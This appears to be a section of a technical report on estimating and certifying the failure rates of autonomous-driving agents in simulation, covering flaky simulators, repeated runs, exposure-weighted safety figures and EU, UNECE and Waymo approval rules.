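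*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with error bounds that hold for a limited number of runs, so testers do not have to rely on large-sample approximations. Such bounds are valuable when a few failures account for most of the weight.

Related methods can also find failures without estimating their frequency. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two of them to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck and found rare failures where plain random testing had found none. This is strong evidence that they work beyond simple academic agents, but testers can't calculate a failure rate from the failures they find unless they know how likely each one is on the road.

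### One failure after a long clean record

Testers usually know something about the agent before they start. Bayesian analysis expresses this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. The available evidence rarely justifies one exact prior, so in conservative Bayesian inference, testers state only the beliefs they can defend and calculate the lowest confidence that any prior compatible with those beliefs would give.

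Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that an agent's failure rate in some class is at most 0.1%, and wants to be 95% sure that it is below 1%. After n clean runs, the lowest possible confidence is

0.9 × 0.999^n / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n)

This reaches 95% after 83 runs, compared with 299 for the ordinary 95% bound. The reduction comes entirely from the assessor's initial 90%, so it is only as trustworthy as the evidence for that figure.

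If run 84 fails, the most sceptical reading is that a good agent would hardly ever fail, so this agent is probably a bad one. How far confidence falls depends on the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible. If that rate is one in a million, confidence drops from 95% to 0.2%, and it takes another 908 clean runs to restore it. If the assessor cannot rule out a rate of zero, no number of clean runs will restore it.

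Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that the answer also depends on what the test log records. They consider a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned action or intervenes. It can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. Their assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions. The monitor then makes about 900 billion correct decisions, followed by one failure. To regain 95% confidence in the bound that the clean record had supported, the assessor needs this many further correct decisions:

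| What the assessor knows | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| That a failure occurred, but not its type | About 10 billion |
| The type, and that each type has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵ | About 10 trillion |
| The type, but not whether a good monitor could be practically immune to it | No number is enough |

In the first case, the requirement stays bounded no matter how long the earlier clean record was. But recovery looks a thousand times easier with the less detailed log than in the second case, even though the monitor and its failure are the same. An assessor who knows that the monitor missed a danger must consider that a good monitor might almost never do so, which makes the failure stronger evidence against this one. If the log omits the type, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest.

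These figures are deliberately pessimistic and count single decisions, so they can't be converted directly into scenarios or miles. The worst-case prior also changes with the results, so the method gives a lower limit on confidence rather than a best estimate. Still, it shows that an assessor should decide before testing begins how to treat failures and what evidence supports any minimum failure rate.

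Salako and Muhammad also consider the case where successive decisions may not be independent. As clean decisions accumulate, the lowest possible confidence in the monitor first rises and then falls towards zero, because an unreliable monitor can also have a long clean record if conditions stay easy. A long record is therefore weaker evidence when the assessor has more doubt about independence.

Moving the car to a new city or type of road raises a similar doubt about old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) notes that assessors often either count the earlier record in full or discard it. It proposes a conservative Bayesian method that gives the earlier record partial weight and combines it with results from the new surroundings.

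## Repeating runs when the simulator does not repeat itself

An agent can pass a concrete scenario once and fail it the next time, even when the scenario, agent and seed are unchanged. Engineers call such tests flaky. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) show two runs of one CARLA scenario in which the agent comes up behind a bicycle, avoiding it in one run and hitting it in the other. In another scenario, a simple controller drives normally in one run, but in the next it leaves the road, enters a car park and crashes into a building.

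### Why the same seed can give a different run

Even with a fixed seed, a simulator can give different results because the computer may do its work in a different order. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the sum. In the usual number format, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the first two numbers are added first, and 0.6 if the last two are. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) points out that rounding errors are repeatable if the order stays the same. But the order can change when a program splits its work into parallel threads, or when a graphics processor (GPU) does many additions at once.

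The order of threads can also affect which random numbers each simulated driver gets. If two drivers draw from the same generator and swap turns, each gets the number the other would have drawn, even with the same seed.

In a closed loop, a tiny difference can grow. *VLG-Drive* (2026) found that GPU calculations changed its agent's first plan by a few centimetres. The car then reached a slightly different position, which changed the next camera image and the next plan.

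Timing can also change a run. If rendering lags behind the physics, the agent may see an outdated scene. If the simulator does not wait for the agent's reply, a car at 100 km/h travels another 1.4 metres before responding to a message that arrives 50 milliseconds late. A tester can prevent this with a fixed time step and a synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for each reply.

Some agents also choose their actions at random, and others may contain software whose results vary between runs. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeated an identical simulation 30 times, and the results varied even without simulated sensor noise. One cause was the program the controller used to calculate steering and speed commands.

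When a simulator runs many copies of a scene at once on a GPU, results can differ between copies as well as between runs. *GPUSimBench* (2026) compared robotics simulators that work this way. Genesis and MJX gave the same results in every copy and every run. Isaac Lab and ManiSkill gave the same results from run to run, but their parallel copies differed. In MuJoCo Playground, the copies agreed but the runs differed. Madrona and MuJoCo Warp varied between both copies and runs.

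### Variation at a T-junction

Chance and colleagues measured how far paths vary in CARLA when no driving agent is involved. They gave cars and pedestrians fixed routes through a T-junction and ran each of six tests 1,000 times. They also ran other programs alongside the simulator to load the processors. For every moment, they calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position across the repeats. The table gives the largest value in each test:

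| Test | All results | Before any collision, processor load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically zero | practically zero |

Collisions caused the largest variation between runs. About five seconds after a car hit the pedestrian, a second, uninvolved car also began to vary. Heavy processor load was the other main cause. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation at 75% load but did not remove it.

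Chance and colleagues recommend ending a run at the first collision. Stopping there doesn't change the collision rate, because the run has already failed, but it can change a driving score, which often depends on what happens afterwards. In Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby's *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026), repeats of one CARLA scenario with the same seed scored either 53.7 or 32.2, although the runs were identical until a collision.

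Rare variation is easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 repeats were almost identical, and the other three differed by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, a tester who ran ten repeats would have a 97% chance of seeing no such deviation, and one who ran 100 would still have a 74% chance.

### How often the result changes

The cars at the T-junction followed fixed routes, so they could not amplify a small difference by reacting to it. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) ran a real driving agent, TransFuser++, in CARLA. They cut 25 long benchmark routes into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each and ran every scenario ten times. For each run, they counted eight kinds of violation, such as colliding with a vehicle or running a red light.

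The counts varied in 40 scenarios, or 31.3%. In one of them, the agent met a red car at a junction. It got through safely in one run, hit the car in another and became stuck in a third. In a fourth run it became stuck, tried to drive on and hit both the car and a motorcyclist.

The share of scenarios that changed between pass and fail may be lower than 31.3%, because a run with two collisions and a run with three both count as failures. In the scenario with the most varied results, the car drove through a street barrier every time, but a software fault made CARLA report between zero and five collisions. Collisions with vehicles varied more than any other violation, which is a problem for tests that count collisions.

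Osikowicz and colleagues attribute the variation to the simulator, because TransFuser++ was no longer learning and they could control its random choices. That does not fully rule out the agent, since the *VLG-Drive* agent was no longer learning either and its GPU calculations still varied. The study also used an old version of CARLA, and later releases are meant to be more repeatable, but *Beyond Infraction Scores* shows that the problem remained in 2026.

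The same researchers ran 200 scenarios ten times each in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, with a small neural network as the agent. Every vehicle followed the same path in all ten runs of a scenario. At first, runs affected each other because MetaDrive did not reset properly between scenarios, so the researchers had to restart the environment before each one.

Amini and colleagues found an even wider range across five combinations of simulator and agent. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four combinations and 100 for the slowest, and ran every test ten times. Depending on the combination and the requirement, between 1% and 74% of tests passed on some runs and failed on others. A lane-keeping test on an empty road was the most stable. In CARLA, considerably more tests were unstable for the end-to-end agent Transfuser than for Pylot, which consists of separate modules.

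Results can vary between runs with one agent but not another, even when the simulator seems stable. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) ran one hard-braking scenario three times with each of two expert drivers, programs whose driving serves as an example for training other agents. The speed of PDM-Lite, which follows written rules, was identical in all three runs. The speed of Think2Drive, which learned by trial and error, had an average standard deviation of 3.02 metres per second, or about 11 km/h. Three runs of one scenario can't show whether Think2Drive varied by itself or amplified small differences in the simulator, but in either case a tester can't establish repeatability with one agent and assume it for another.

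### Finding where two runs part

Before the main test, a tester can measure the variation and look for its source:

1. Fix everything that can be fixed: the command, software versions, computer, time step and all seeds. Restart the simulator before every run.
2. Pick a random sample of scenarios and run each one several times. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run.
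3. Record the position of every road user, the agent's inputs and actions, and the processor load at each time step.
4. Compare the runs of each scenario and find the first moment at which they differ by more than a set tolerance. Chance and colleagues used one centimetre.
5. Check what changed first. If the agent received identical inputs but acted differently, the agent is a source. If another car moved differently before the agent did, the source is probably in the simulator. Replacing the agent with a recorded list of commands is a further check, because any variation that remains must come from elsewhere.
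6. Report the share of scenarios whose verdict changed, together with the number of repeats. More repeats reveal more changes, so the share means little without that number.

Unreliable runs also make it harder to find what causes a failure. Delta debugging cuts a long failing test down to the part that causes the failure. It divides the test into pieces, runs them separately and keeps a smaller version whenever it still fails. It stops when removing any remaining element would make the failure disappear.

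This breaks down if a failure appears in only 60% of runs, because a single run without the failure can make the search discard the part that causes it. With one run per version, a search that must detect the failure ten times in a row would succeed only 0.6% of the time. Running each version five times, and keeping it if any run fails, would raise that to 90%.

But five runs take five times as long, and one of them may fail for an unrelated reason. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* therefore groups similar failures and compares them statistically. To save time, it provisionally accepts promising cuts to the test, checks them later with repeated runs and undoes any that prove wrong. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because they left out events that added irrelevant variation. The method worked on a lift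 system, a small rover and a robot arm. It would clearly be useful for long driving routes, but the experiments did not include any.

### Why repeats do not replace new scenarios

Repeating ten scenarios 20 times gives 200 results, but they still come from only ten scenarios. The formula for runs that share a street applies here too, with m runs per scenario and a correlation of r between their results. For N runs in total,

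effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

The correlation is 1 if every scenario either always passes or always fails, in which case repeats add nothing. It is 0 if the agent is equally likely to fail in every scenario, in which case a repeat is as good as a new scenario. Suppose an agent fails in 55% of runs in two scenarios out of eleven and never fails in the other nine. Its overall failure rate is 10%, and r is 0.5. With these values, a tester could divide 200 runs as follows:

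| Scenarios | Runs of each | Effective sample size | Standard error of the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 2 | 133 | 2.6 points |
| 40 | 5 | 67 | 3.7 points |
| 20 | 10 | 36 | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 20 | 19 | 6.9 points |

Even with unlimited repeats, ten scenarios would give an effective sample size of no more than 10 / 0.5 = 20 independent runs. If a tester entered 200 runs when the effective sample size is 19, the binomial intervals from the previous section would be far too narrow.

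Two runs per scenario are enough to estimate r. If p is the overall failure rate and D is the share of scenarios whose two verdicts differ, then

r = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p))

In the example, D is 9%, so r = 1 − 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. With ten runs of the same agent instead of two, the verdict would almost certainly change in both unstable scenarios, and the share of scenarios with changing verdicts would double to 18%.

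If a new scenario costs no more than a repeat, running as many scenarios as possible once each gives the most precise rate for a class. When scenarios are expensive to build, repeats become worthwhile, and the best number of runs per scenario is about √(c(1 − r)/r), where c is the cost of building a scenario divided by the cost of one run. With c = 9 and r = 0.5, that is three runs.

RepeRuns are also the right choice when the question is about particular scenarios. For example, if an agent fails one scenario in 30% of runs, a single pass after a repair is very weak evidence that the repair worked, because the agent would have passed 70% of the time without it. The agent has to pass nine times in a row before the chance of doing so without any improvement falls below 5%.

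A tester who repeats runs must also decide how to combine the verdicts. If a scenario counts as failed when any of ten runs fails, a 5% failure rate per run becomes a 40% failure rate per scenario. Amini and colleagues found between 12 and 888 more failures when they kept the worst of several runs instead of running each test once. Retrying failed tests lowers the measured failure rate, because an agent that fails half the time will fail three attempts in a row only 12.5% of the time.

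Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, left flaky tests out of their data. That may be reasonable when training a program to predict test results, but it would distort a failure rate. In the example with eleven scenarios, leaving out the two unstable ones would reduce the agent's failure rate from 10% to zero. Averaging over all runs avoids these distortions.

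### Variation between training runs

Developers who compare training methods also need to train each agent several times. The uncertainty in a method's average failure rate is then roughly

variance = T/t + S/k + R/(t × k × m)

for t trained agents tested on the same k scenarios with m runs each. T is the variance between trained agents, S the variance between scenarios and R the variance between runs of one scenario.

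If trained agents differ by a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, as PlanT 2.0 did on Bench2Drive, and fail at the rates in the example above, testing one agent twice on each of 100 scenarios gives a standard error of 4.2 points. Increasing to four runs per scenario lowers it only to 4.1, while training three agents lowers it to 3.0.

*VLG-Drive* measured both kinds of variation, though on different benchmarks. When 54 simulated scenarios were rerun on the same GPU model, individual scores varied with a standard deviation of 12 points out of 100. The average over all 54 moved by 0.4 points, because the differences largely cancelled out. On a different GPU model, individual scores varied by 16 points and the average of 55 scenarios moved by 1.4. Over the full 420 scenarios, a standard deviation of 12 points adds about 0.6 points of uncertainty to the average.

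In one study, researchers trained a driving agent and a simpler variant three times each to measure variation between training runs, and scored them on NavHard, a benchmark based on recorded driving. The agent scored 31.8, 31.8 and 31.4, and the variant scored 28.4, 30.5 and 30.0. Every run of the agent beat every run of the variant, but the size of the lead depended on which runs were compared. The paper's main comparison uses the first run of each, which gives a lead of 3.4 points, while the average lead across all three runs is 2.0 points. The first comparison gives a larger lead mainly because the variant's first run was its weakest.

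### When simulators disagree

A failure that appears every time in one simulator may be absent in another. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, a lane-keeping agent on a 70-metre road with three bends stayed in its lane in the Udacity simulator but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. Repeating the run in Udacity would not have revealed the disagreement, because repeats can't expose a simulator error that occurs in every run.

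The study searched for failures in one simulator or in two at once, then reran a selection of the failures five times in each simulator the search had not used. A failure counted as valid only if it appeared in every rerun. On average, 47% of the failures from a single simulator were valid, compared with 70% of those from a pair.

Part of this difference arises because failures found in one simulator had to recur in two others, while those found in a pair had to recur in only one. If each additional simulator independently confirmed 70% of failures, 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of those from a single-simulator search would pass the check, almost exactly the observed figure. The result is therefore good evidence that many failures depend on the simulator, but weaker evidence that searching in two simulators at once is better than searching in one and checking afterwards.

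The researchers reran only failures, so the percentages do not measure how many dangerous scenarios a single simulator wrongly passes. These wrong passes are the more serious errors in a safety test. A tester with access to a second simulator should therefore also rerun some passes, especially those in which the agent narrowly avoided a collision.

A result is more credible when simulators agree on it, but they may share the same simplifications. When they disagree, the tester cannot rely on a majority vote, because the simulator that differs may be the most realistic. The tester can report each simulator's failure rate separately and investigate the scenarios where their results differ, if possible by comparing them with test-track measurements.

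## Combining classes into one safety figure and a decision

After the runs, the tester has a failure rate for each class. To approve an agent, release a new version or choose between two competitors, the tester has to reach a single verdict, and so must decide how much each class counts. Two testers with identical results can reach opposite verdicts if they weight the classes differently.

### Pooled, class-averaged and exposure-weighted rates

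The pooled rate is the share of all test runs that ended in a collision. A class with more runs counts for more, even if it has more runs only because its scenarios were easy to write. The pooled rate therefore estimates the risk on the road only if each class makes up the same share of the runs as it does of real traffic. Random draws from a realistic traffic generator meet this condition, but most lists of staged scenarios do not.

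A pooled failure rate can rise when the agent improves in every class, if the mix of test runs also changes. Suppose an agent fails 1% of 900 runs in an easy class and 20% of 100 runs in a hard one, which gives a pooled rate of 2.9%. Its developers then cut the two failure rates to 0.8% and 18%, while the testers change the mix to 500 runs in each class. The pooled rate rises to 9.4%.

The class-averaged rate is the mean of the class failure rates, however many runs each class has. It suits a test of all-round skill because a large class cannot outweigh a small one, but it depends on how the test's author divides scenarios into classes. An agent that fails 10% of cut-ins and 1% of scenarios with a slow car ahead has a class average of 5.5%. If the author splits the cut-ins into two classes and the agent fails 10% of each, the average rises to 7%.

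The exposure-weighted rate estimates how often the agent would fail on the road. Zhao and colleagues give the identity behind it. If wᵢ is the share of all real scenarios that belong to class i, and pᵢ is the agent's failure rate in that class, then

overall failure probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

If the exposures are frequencies per hour instead of shares, the same sum gives failures per hour.

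The identity holds only if every scenario in the operational design domain belongs to exactly one class and each pᵢ is the failure rate over the class as it occurs in real traffic. Testers easily overlook the second condition. The example agent crashes in 21.6% of the coarse-grid cut-ins, but in only about 1.2% of draws from a distribution in which large speed differences are rare. If that distribution matched real traffic, a tester who multiplied the grid rate by a perfectly accurate exposure figure would still overstate the risk from cut-ins by a factor of 18.

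If the tester knows the weights and draws nᵢ independent scenarios in each class, the variance of the estimated total is

variance = w₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + w₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + … + wₙ²pₙ(1 − pₙ)/nₙ

The standard error is the square root of this sum. Because the formula squares the weights, a rough estimate for a rare class adds little to this error, though the tester still knows little about that class.

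### When the weights decide the winner

Suppose all traffic consists of two classes. In class 1, the agent comes up behind a slow car, and in class 2, a pedestrian steps into the road. Agent A fails 1% of class 1 and 20% of class 2. Agent B fails 4% and 5%. If w is the weight of class 2, A's total failure rate is 1% + 19% × w and B's is 4% + 1% × w.

| Weight of class 2 | Agent A | Agent B | Safer agent |
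|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 4.1% | A |
| 1/6 | 4.2% | 4.2% | Tie |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 4.2% | B |
| 0.5 (class average) | 10.5% | 4.5% | B |

If pedestrian scenarios actually make up a tenth of the total, A has fewer crashes. A benchmark that reports the average of the two class rates would put B far ahead, as would a pooled rate from a test with equal numbers of runs in each class. A pooled rate from 800 runs in class 1 and 200 in class 2 would put B slightly ahead.

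The two agents tie when class 2 has a weight of 3 / (3 + 15) = 1/6, where 3 is A's lead in class 1 and 15 is B's lead in class 2, both in percentage points. A tester with only a rough idea of the exposures can still use this result, because they only need to judge whether class 2's true weight could be above 1/6. If one agent had the lower failure rate in both classes, it would win under every set of weights, as long as both agents got the same ones.

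The weights also affect how strong the evidence for a lead is. With 500 independent runs per class for each agent, A's lead at a weight of 0.1 is 1.2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.9, so it could easily be due to chance. B's lead under equal weights is 6 points with a standard error of 1.1. The same runs give strong evidence that B has the better class average but only weak evidence that A has the better exposure-weighted rate. Detecting A's lead with 80% power would take about 2,250 runs per class for each agent.

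### Where exposure figures come from

Most exposure figures come from recorded traffic, where a program finds and counts the scenarios of each class. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's non-binding guidance to its approval rules, recommends collecting this data for the operational design domain in question. It warns that existing crash and driving data is hard to break down by the conditions of one domain. Databases also record severity in different ways, and the most severe events are scarce in all of them.

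A small recording can leave the winner open. If 10 of 100 recorded scenarios belong to class 2, the estimated weight is 0.1, but the Wilson interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%. It includes the tie at one sixth, so the recording does not settle which agent is safer. With 100 out of 1,000, the interval is 8.3% to 12.0%, and A is safer throughout. These intervals assume independent recordings. To include this uncertainty in the standard error of the total, a tester who estimated the weights from N recorded scenarios adds

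(w₁p₁² + w₂p₂² + … + wₙpₙ² − total²) / N

to the variance, where "total" is the exposure-weighted rate.

Recording more driving does not help if it comes from the wrong place. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) compared driving data from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, with data from San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo's cars met eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the denser areas. Scooter and skateboard riders who passed both close and fast were 17 times as frequent there. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler.

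Suppose class 2 makes up 3% of scenarios in the suburb and is eight times as frequent in the city, while class 1 stays the same. The weight of class 2 rises to 0.24 / (0.97 + 0.24), or about 20%. A is then safer in the suburb, with a failure rate of 1.6% against B's 4.0%, but B is safer in the city, with 4.2% against A's 4.8%. The number of pedestrians is only a stand-in for the number who step in front of a car, but with a difference this large, it is risky to use one city's exposure figures for another. Exposure also changes over time, for example when a city builds or digs up roads, and Zhao and colleagues list estimating it as an open problem.

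An error in a class's weight matters most when the class has a high failure rate. In the earlier budget example, the class with a stationary car that appears suddenly had a weight of 2% and a failure rate of 30%, and the overall failure rate was 1.9%. If the true weight of that class is 4%, and the slow-car class's is 78% instead of 80%, the overall rate is 2.5%. This error of 0.6 percentage points is larger than the standard error of about 0.4 points from 1,000 simulated runs, and more runs would not reduce it.

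A tester can avoid explicit weights by running the new software on recordings of entire trips, a method that Ciuffo and colleagues also accept. Each class then appears as often as it did on those trips. The drawback is that rare hazards are as rare in the test as on the road, so Ciuffo and colleagues suggest looking for near-failures in the replayed trips and turning them into new staged scenarios.

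### A tolerable rate for each class

Even a correct overall rate can hide an intolerable weakness in one class. Myers and Saigol therefore set a separate limit for each class in their 2020 proposal for MUSICC, a British catalogue of scenarios for approving automated vehicles. They apply the limits to functional scenarios, which can each include several logical classes.

The proposal has two kinds of rule. Prescriptive rules allow no exceptions, so an agent that collides when every other road user is behaving reasonably fails the whole assessment. Risk-based rules cover situations in which a good agent might occasionally do badly, such as a collision after another driver acts unreasonably, or a gap that becomes too short. For these, a program gives each run a severity level, and the agent fails only if bad outcomes are too frequent.

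The regulator chooses a tolerable rate per hour for each severity level. The tester divides that rate by exposure to get the acceptable share of bad runs, then draws concrete scenarios from a distribution that approximates real traffic, runs them and compares the observed share with the acceptable one. Each limit covers outcomes of that severity or worse. Otherwise, an agent with too many short gaps could pass if some of those runs ended in crashes instead.

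Exposure and the realistic distribution within each functional scenario are both necessary here because the tolerable rate is per hour on the road, while test results are per scenario. But the number of runs does not have to follow exposure, so the tester can use most of the runs on the demanding functional scenarios.

Myers and Saigol considered comparing the agent with a standard driving program but decided against it, because the regulator would have to build that program and prove that it was safe. Developers might also copy the program's decisions if an agent had to match it in every scenario.

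Their scheme lets the regulator decide whether to presume that the agent exceeds the limit until the test shows otherwise, or that it meets the limit. The choice can decide the verdict, because for a common scenario even 10 million runs may prove neither that the agent is safe enough nor that it is too dangerous. The second presumption requires much less testing, but it rewards a developer for running too few tests to find anything. Where serious crashes are too rare to count, Myers and Saigol suggest watching less serious outcomes, such as short gaps, on the principle that minor and major accidents tend to rise and fall together. Such outcomes are a reasonable warning sign, but their absence is weak proof of safety, since an agent could keep long gaps and still fail to see a pedestrian.

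An agent can also meet the limit for every class and still have too high a total crash rate. If it causes fatal crashes in each of 100 functional scenarios at exactly the tolerable rate of one per 10 million hours, it causes one every 100,000 hours overall. A regulator who sets limits per class has to divide an overall limit among the functional scenarios, or check the overall rate as well.

### Waymo's comparison with a model driver

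ISO 34502, the international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, describes two ways to set a safety target. One is an upper limit on how often the agent behaves dangerously, as in MUSICC. The other is a reference model of a driver, whose performance the agent must match. Kusano and colleagues explain how Waymo combines elements of both in the collision avoidance test it runs before starting driverless service in a new area.

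The test covers conflicts that someone else starts, such as a driver running a red light. Waymo simulates each scenario separately with its own agent and with a model driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). Unlike any real person, NIEON is always sober and always looking at the hazard. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, it prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk when it took the place of the road user who had to respond. Its reaction times come from human data, and Waymo can make the test stricter by shortening them. Waymo sets a stricter standard for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

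Waymo groups the scenarios by the type of conflict and the other road user. The agent must do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious-injury events, in each group and in the totals for vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the probability of serious injury, as estimated by an injury model, is at least 5% for a crash between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

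Waymo uses this test to check that the agent has the skills that the operational design domain demands, including for emergencies too rare to matter much in a weighted average. It does not weight the scenarios by exposure or use the test to estimate a crash rate. Waymo estimates performance in ordinary driving separately, by simulating the agent on recorded drives. Exposure does influence the choice of scenarios. After studying the San Francisco data, Waymo added pedestrians who break away from a crowd, scooter riders who suddenly leave a crosswalk, and a person jumping from the back of a double-parked lorry.

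Judging the agent by group is a compromise between judging the total and judging every scenario. A good total could hide poor results with cyclists. But requiring the agent to beat NIEON in every scenario would be unfair, because the test simulates NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, and counts only the best outcome. A human driver has to choose one maneuver without knowing how the others would have ended.

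To check that a group of scenarios is informative, Waymo varies NIEON's reaction time in fixed steps. If the slower versions do not fail significantly more often, the scenarios are too easy or too hard to separate good driving from bad, and the testers add more scenarios. Kusano and colleagues argue that trivial and unavoidable scenarios would not change the comparison, because the agent and NIEON would have the same outcome. This is true of unavoidable scenarios, but in an easy one the agent may fail where NIEON passes, as the reversals that Li and colleagues found in other agents suggest. Waymo relies on its other methods to find such failures.

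Even without exposure weights, some scenario types count more than others. Waymo adds up collisions within a group, so the types with the most scenarios count most. For example, a group might have 80 scenarios in which a vehicle crosses straight ahead and 20 in which one turns left across the agent's path. If NIEON collides in 8 of the crossing scenarios and 4 of the left-turn scenarios, and the agent collides in 2 and 9, the agent passes with 11 collisions to NIEON's 12, although it collides more than twice as often as NIEON in the left-turn scenarios.

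A group can also pass narrowly by chance. When Waymo repeated the evaluation about ten times with the same software, the number of collisions in a group changed by at most 1.5% of the group's scenarios in 95% of cases. In a group of 200 scenarios, that is up to three collisions, which is enough to turn a narrow pass into a failure.

### One set of results, opposite verdicts

Agents A and B show how much the decision depends on the rule. Suppose class 1 occurs nine times an hour and class 2 once, so class 2 again has a weight of 0.1. The limits below are invented and far looser than any regulator would accept.

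| Rule | Class 1 limit | Class 2 limit | Agent A (1%, 20%) | Agent B (4%, 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure-weighted rate of at most 3% | None | None | Passes with 2.9% | Fails with 4.1% |
| At most 0.25 collisions per hour from each class, as in MUSICC | 2.8% | 25% | Passes | Fails in class 1 |
| No worse in either class than a model driver who fails 5% and 10% | 5% | 10% | Fails in class 2 | Passes |

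The first two rules favour A because it crashes less often per hour of driving. The third favours B because A hits pedestrians twice as often as the model driver does. Collisions are seldom equally bad, though both choices would be defensible if they were. If a collision with a pedestrian counts more than 1.8 times as much as one with a slow car, B is the better agent even with exposure weights. A decision rule therefore has to specify how to treat severity, which a single collision rate cannot do.

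### What European approval rules require

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union. It requires a minimum set of scenarios, including lane changes, turning across traffic, emergency braking for pedestrians, and motorway entries and exits. Scenarios outside the vehicle's operational design domain do not apply. The manufacturer must add others to cover all "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations, including technical failures, and document how it generated them.

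The approval authority chooses the parameter values for its own tests. The regulation requires these values to give "sufficient test coverage" but doesn't set a percentage. The authority may use simulation, but it must also conduct or witness physical tests.

Many of the pass criteria are physical thresholds. For a cut-in, the agent must avoid a collision if the time to collision, when the other car enters its lane, is above

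v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the closing speed, β the agent's maximum braking, ρ the delay before it starts to brake and τ the time it takes to reach full braking. For vehicles whose passengers all sit with seat belts on, the regulation sets these at 6 m/s², 0.1 seconds and 0.3 seconds. The requirement applies only if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

At a closing speed of 40 km/h, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 13.1 metres. The example agent needs 23.5 metres, so it would fail. Of its 35 crashes on the coarse grid, 21 are in scenarios where the regulation requires it to avoid the collision, and the other 14 are in scenarios where the gap is below the threshold. An agent that crashed only in those 14 would meet the cut-in requirement despite a crash rate of 8.6% on that grid, so a crash rate alone cannot show whether an agent complies.

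In other scenarios too, an agent can collide and still meet the regulation. If an obstacle hides a crossing pedestrian, the agent must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h, but need not avoid the collision.

Besides these tests, the manufacturer has to show that the system is no riskier than manually driven vehicles, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Good results with slow cars therefore cannot make up for poor results with pedestrians. The manufacturer chooses the measure of overall risk. The rate suggested in a footnote is one death per 10 million hours of operation. Demonstrating that rate directly with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death.

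The regulation does not prescribe a formula for combining the scenarios. In their guidance, Ciuffo and colleagues describe simulating all the nominal and critical scenarios and weighting each by how often it occurs. They caution against just adding up the remaining risks, because the hazards that remain after the other tests tend to appear only under rare and unusual conditions. Comparing each scenario with human driving is harder still, because it requires a human crash rate for that scenario, which the databases seldom provide.

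For cars that park themselves, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaces the thresholds with a stricter rule. At up to 30 km/h, the vehicle must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in its path. One test uses the smallest object that the system must detect, placed in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve and at the top of a ramp. The approval authority sets the pass criteria.

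### The 2026 UN rules

The United Nations has moved away from fixed tests. On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to the meeting records in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

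UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for a parallel global technical regulation, requires manufacturers to provide evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the manufacturer decides how to apply that standard and must explain its choice. A proposed text for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that no single approach is presumed better. One company could therefore present an exposure-weighted crash rate and another a comparison with a model driver. This leaves room for better methods, but the results of two approved systems may not be comparable.

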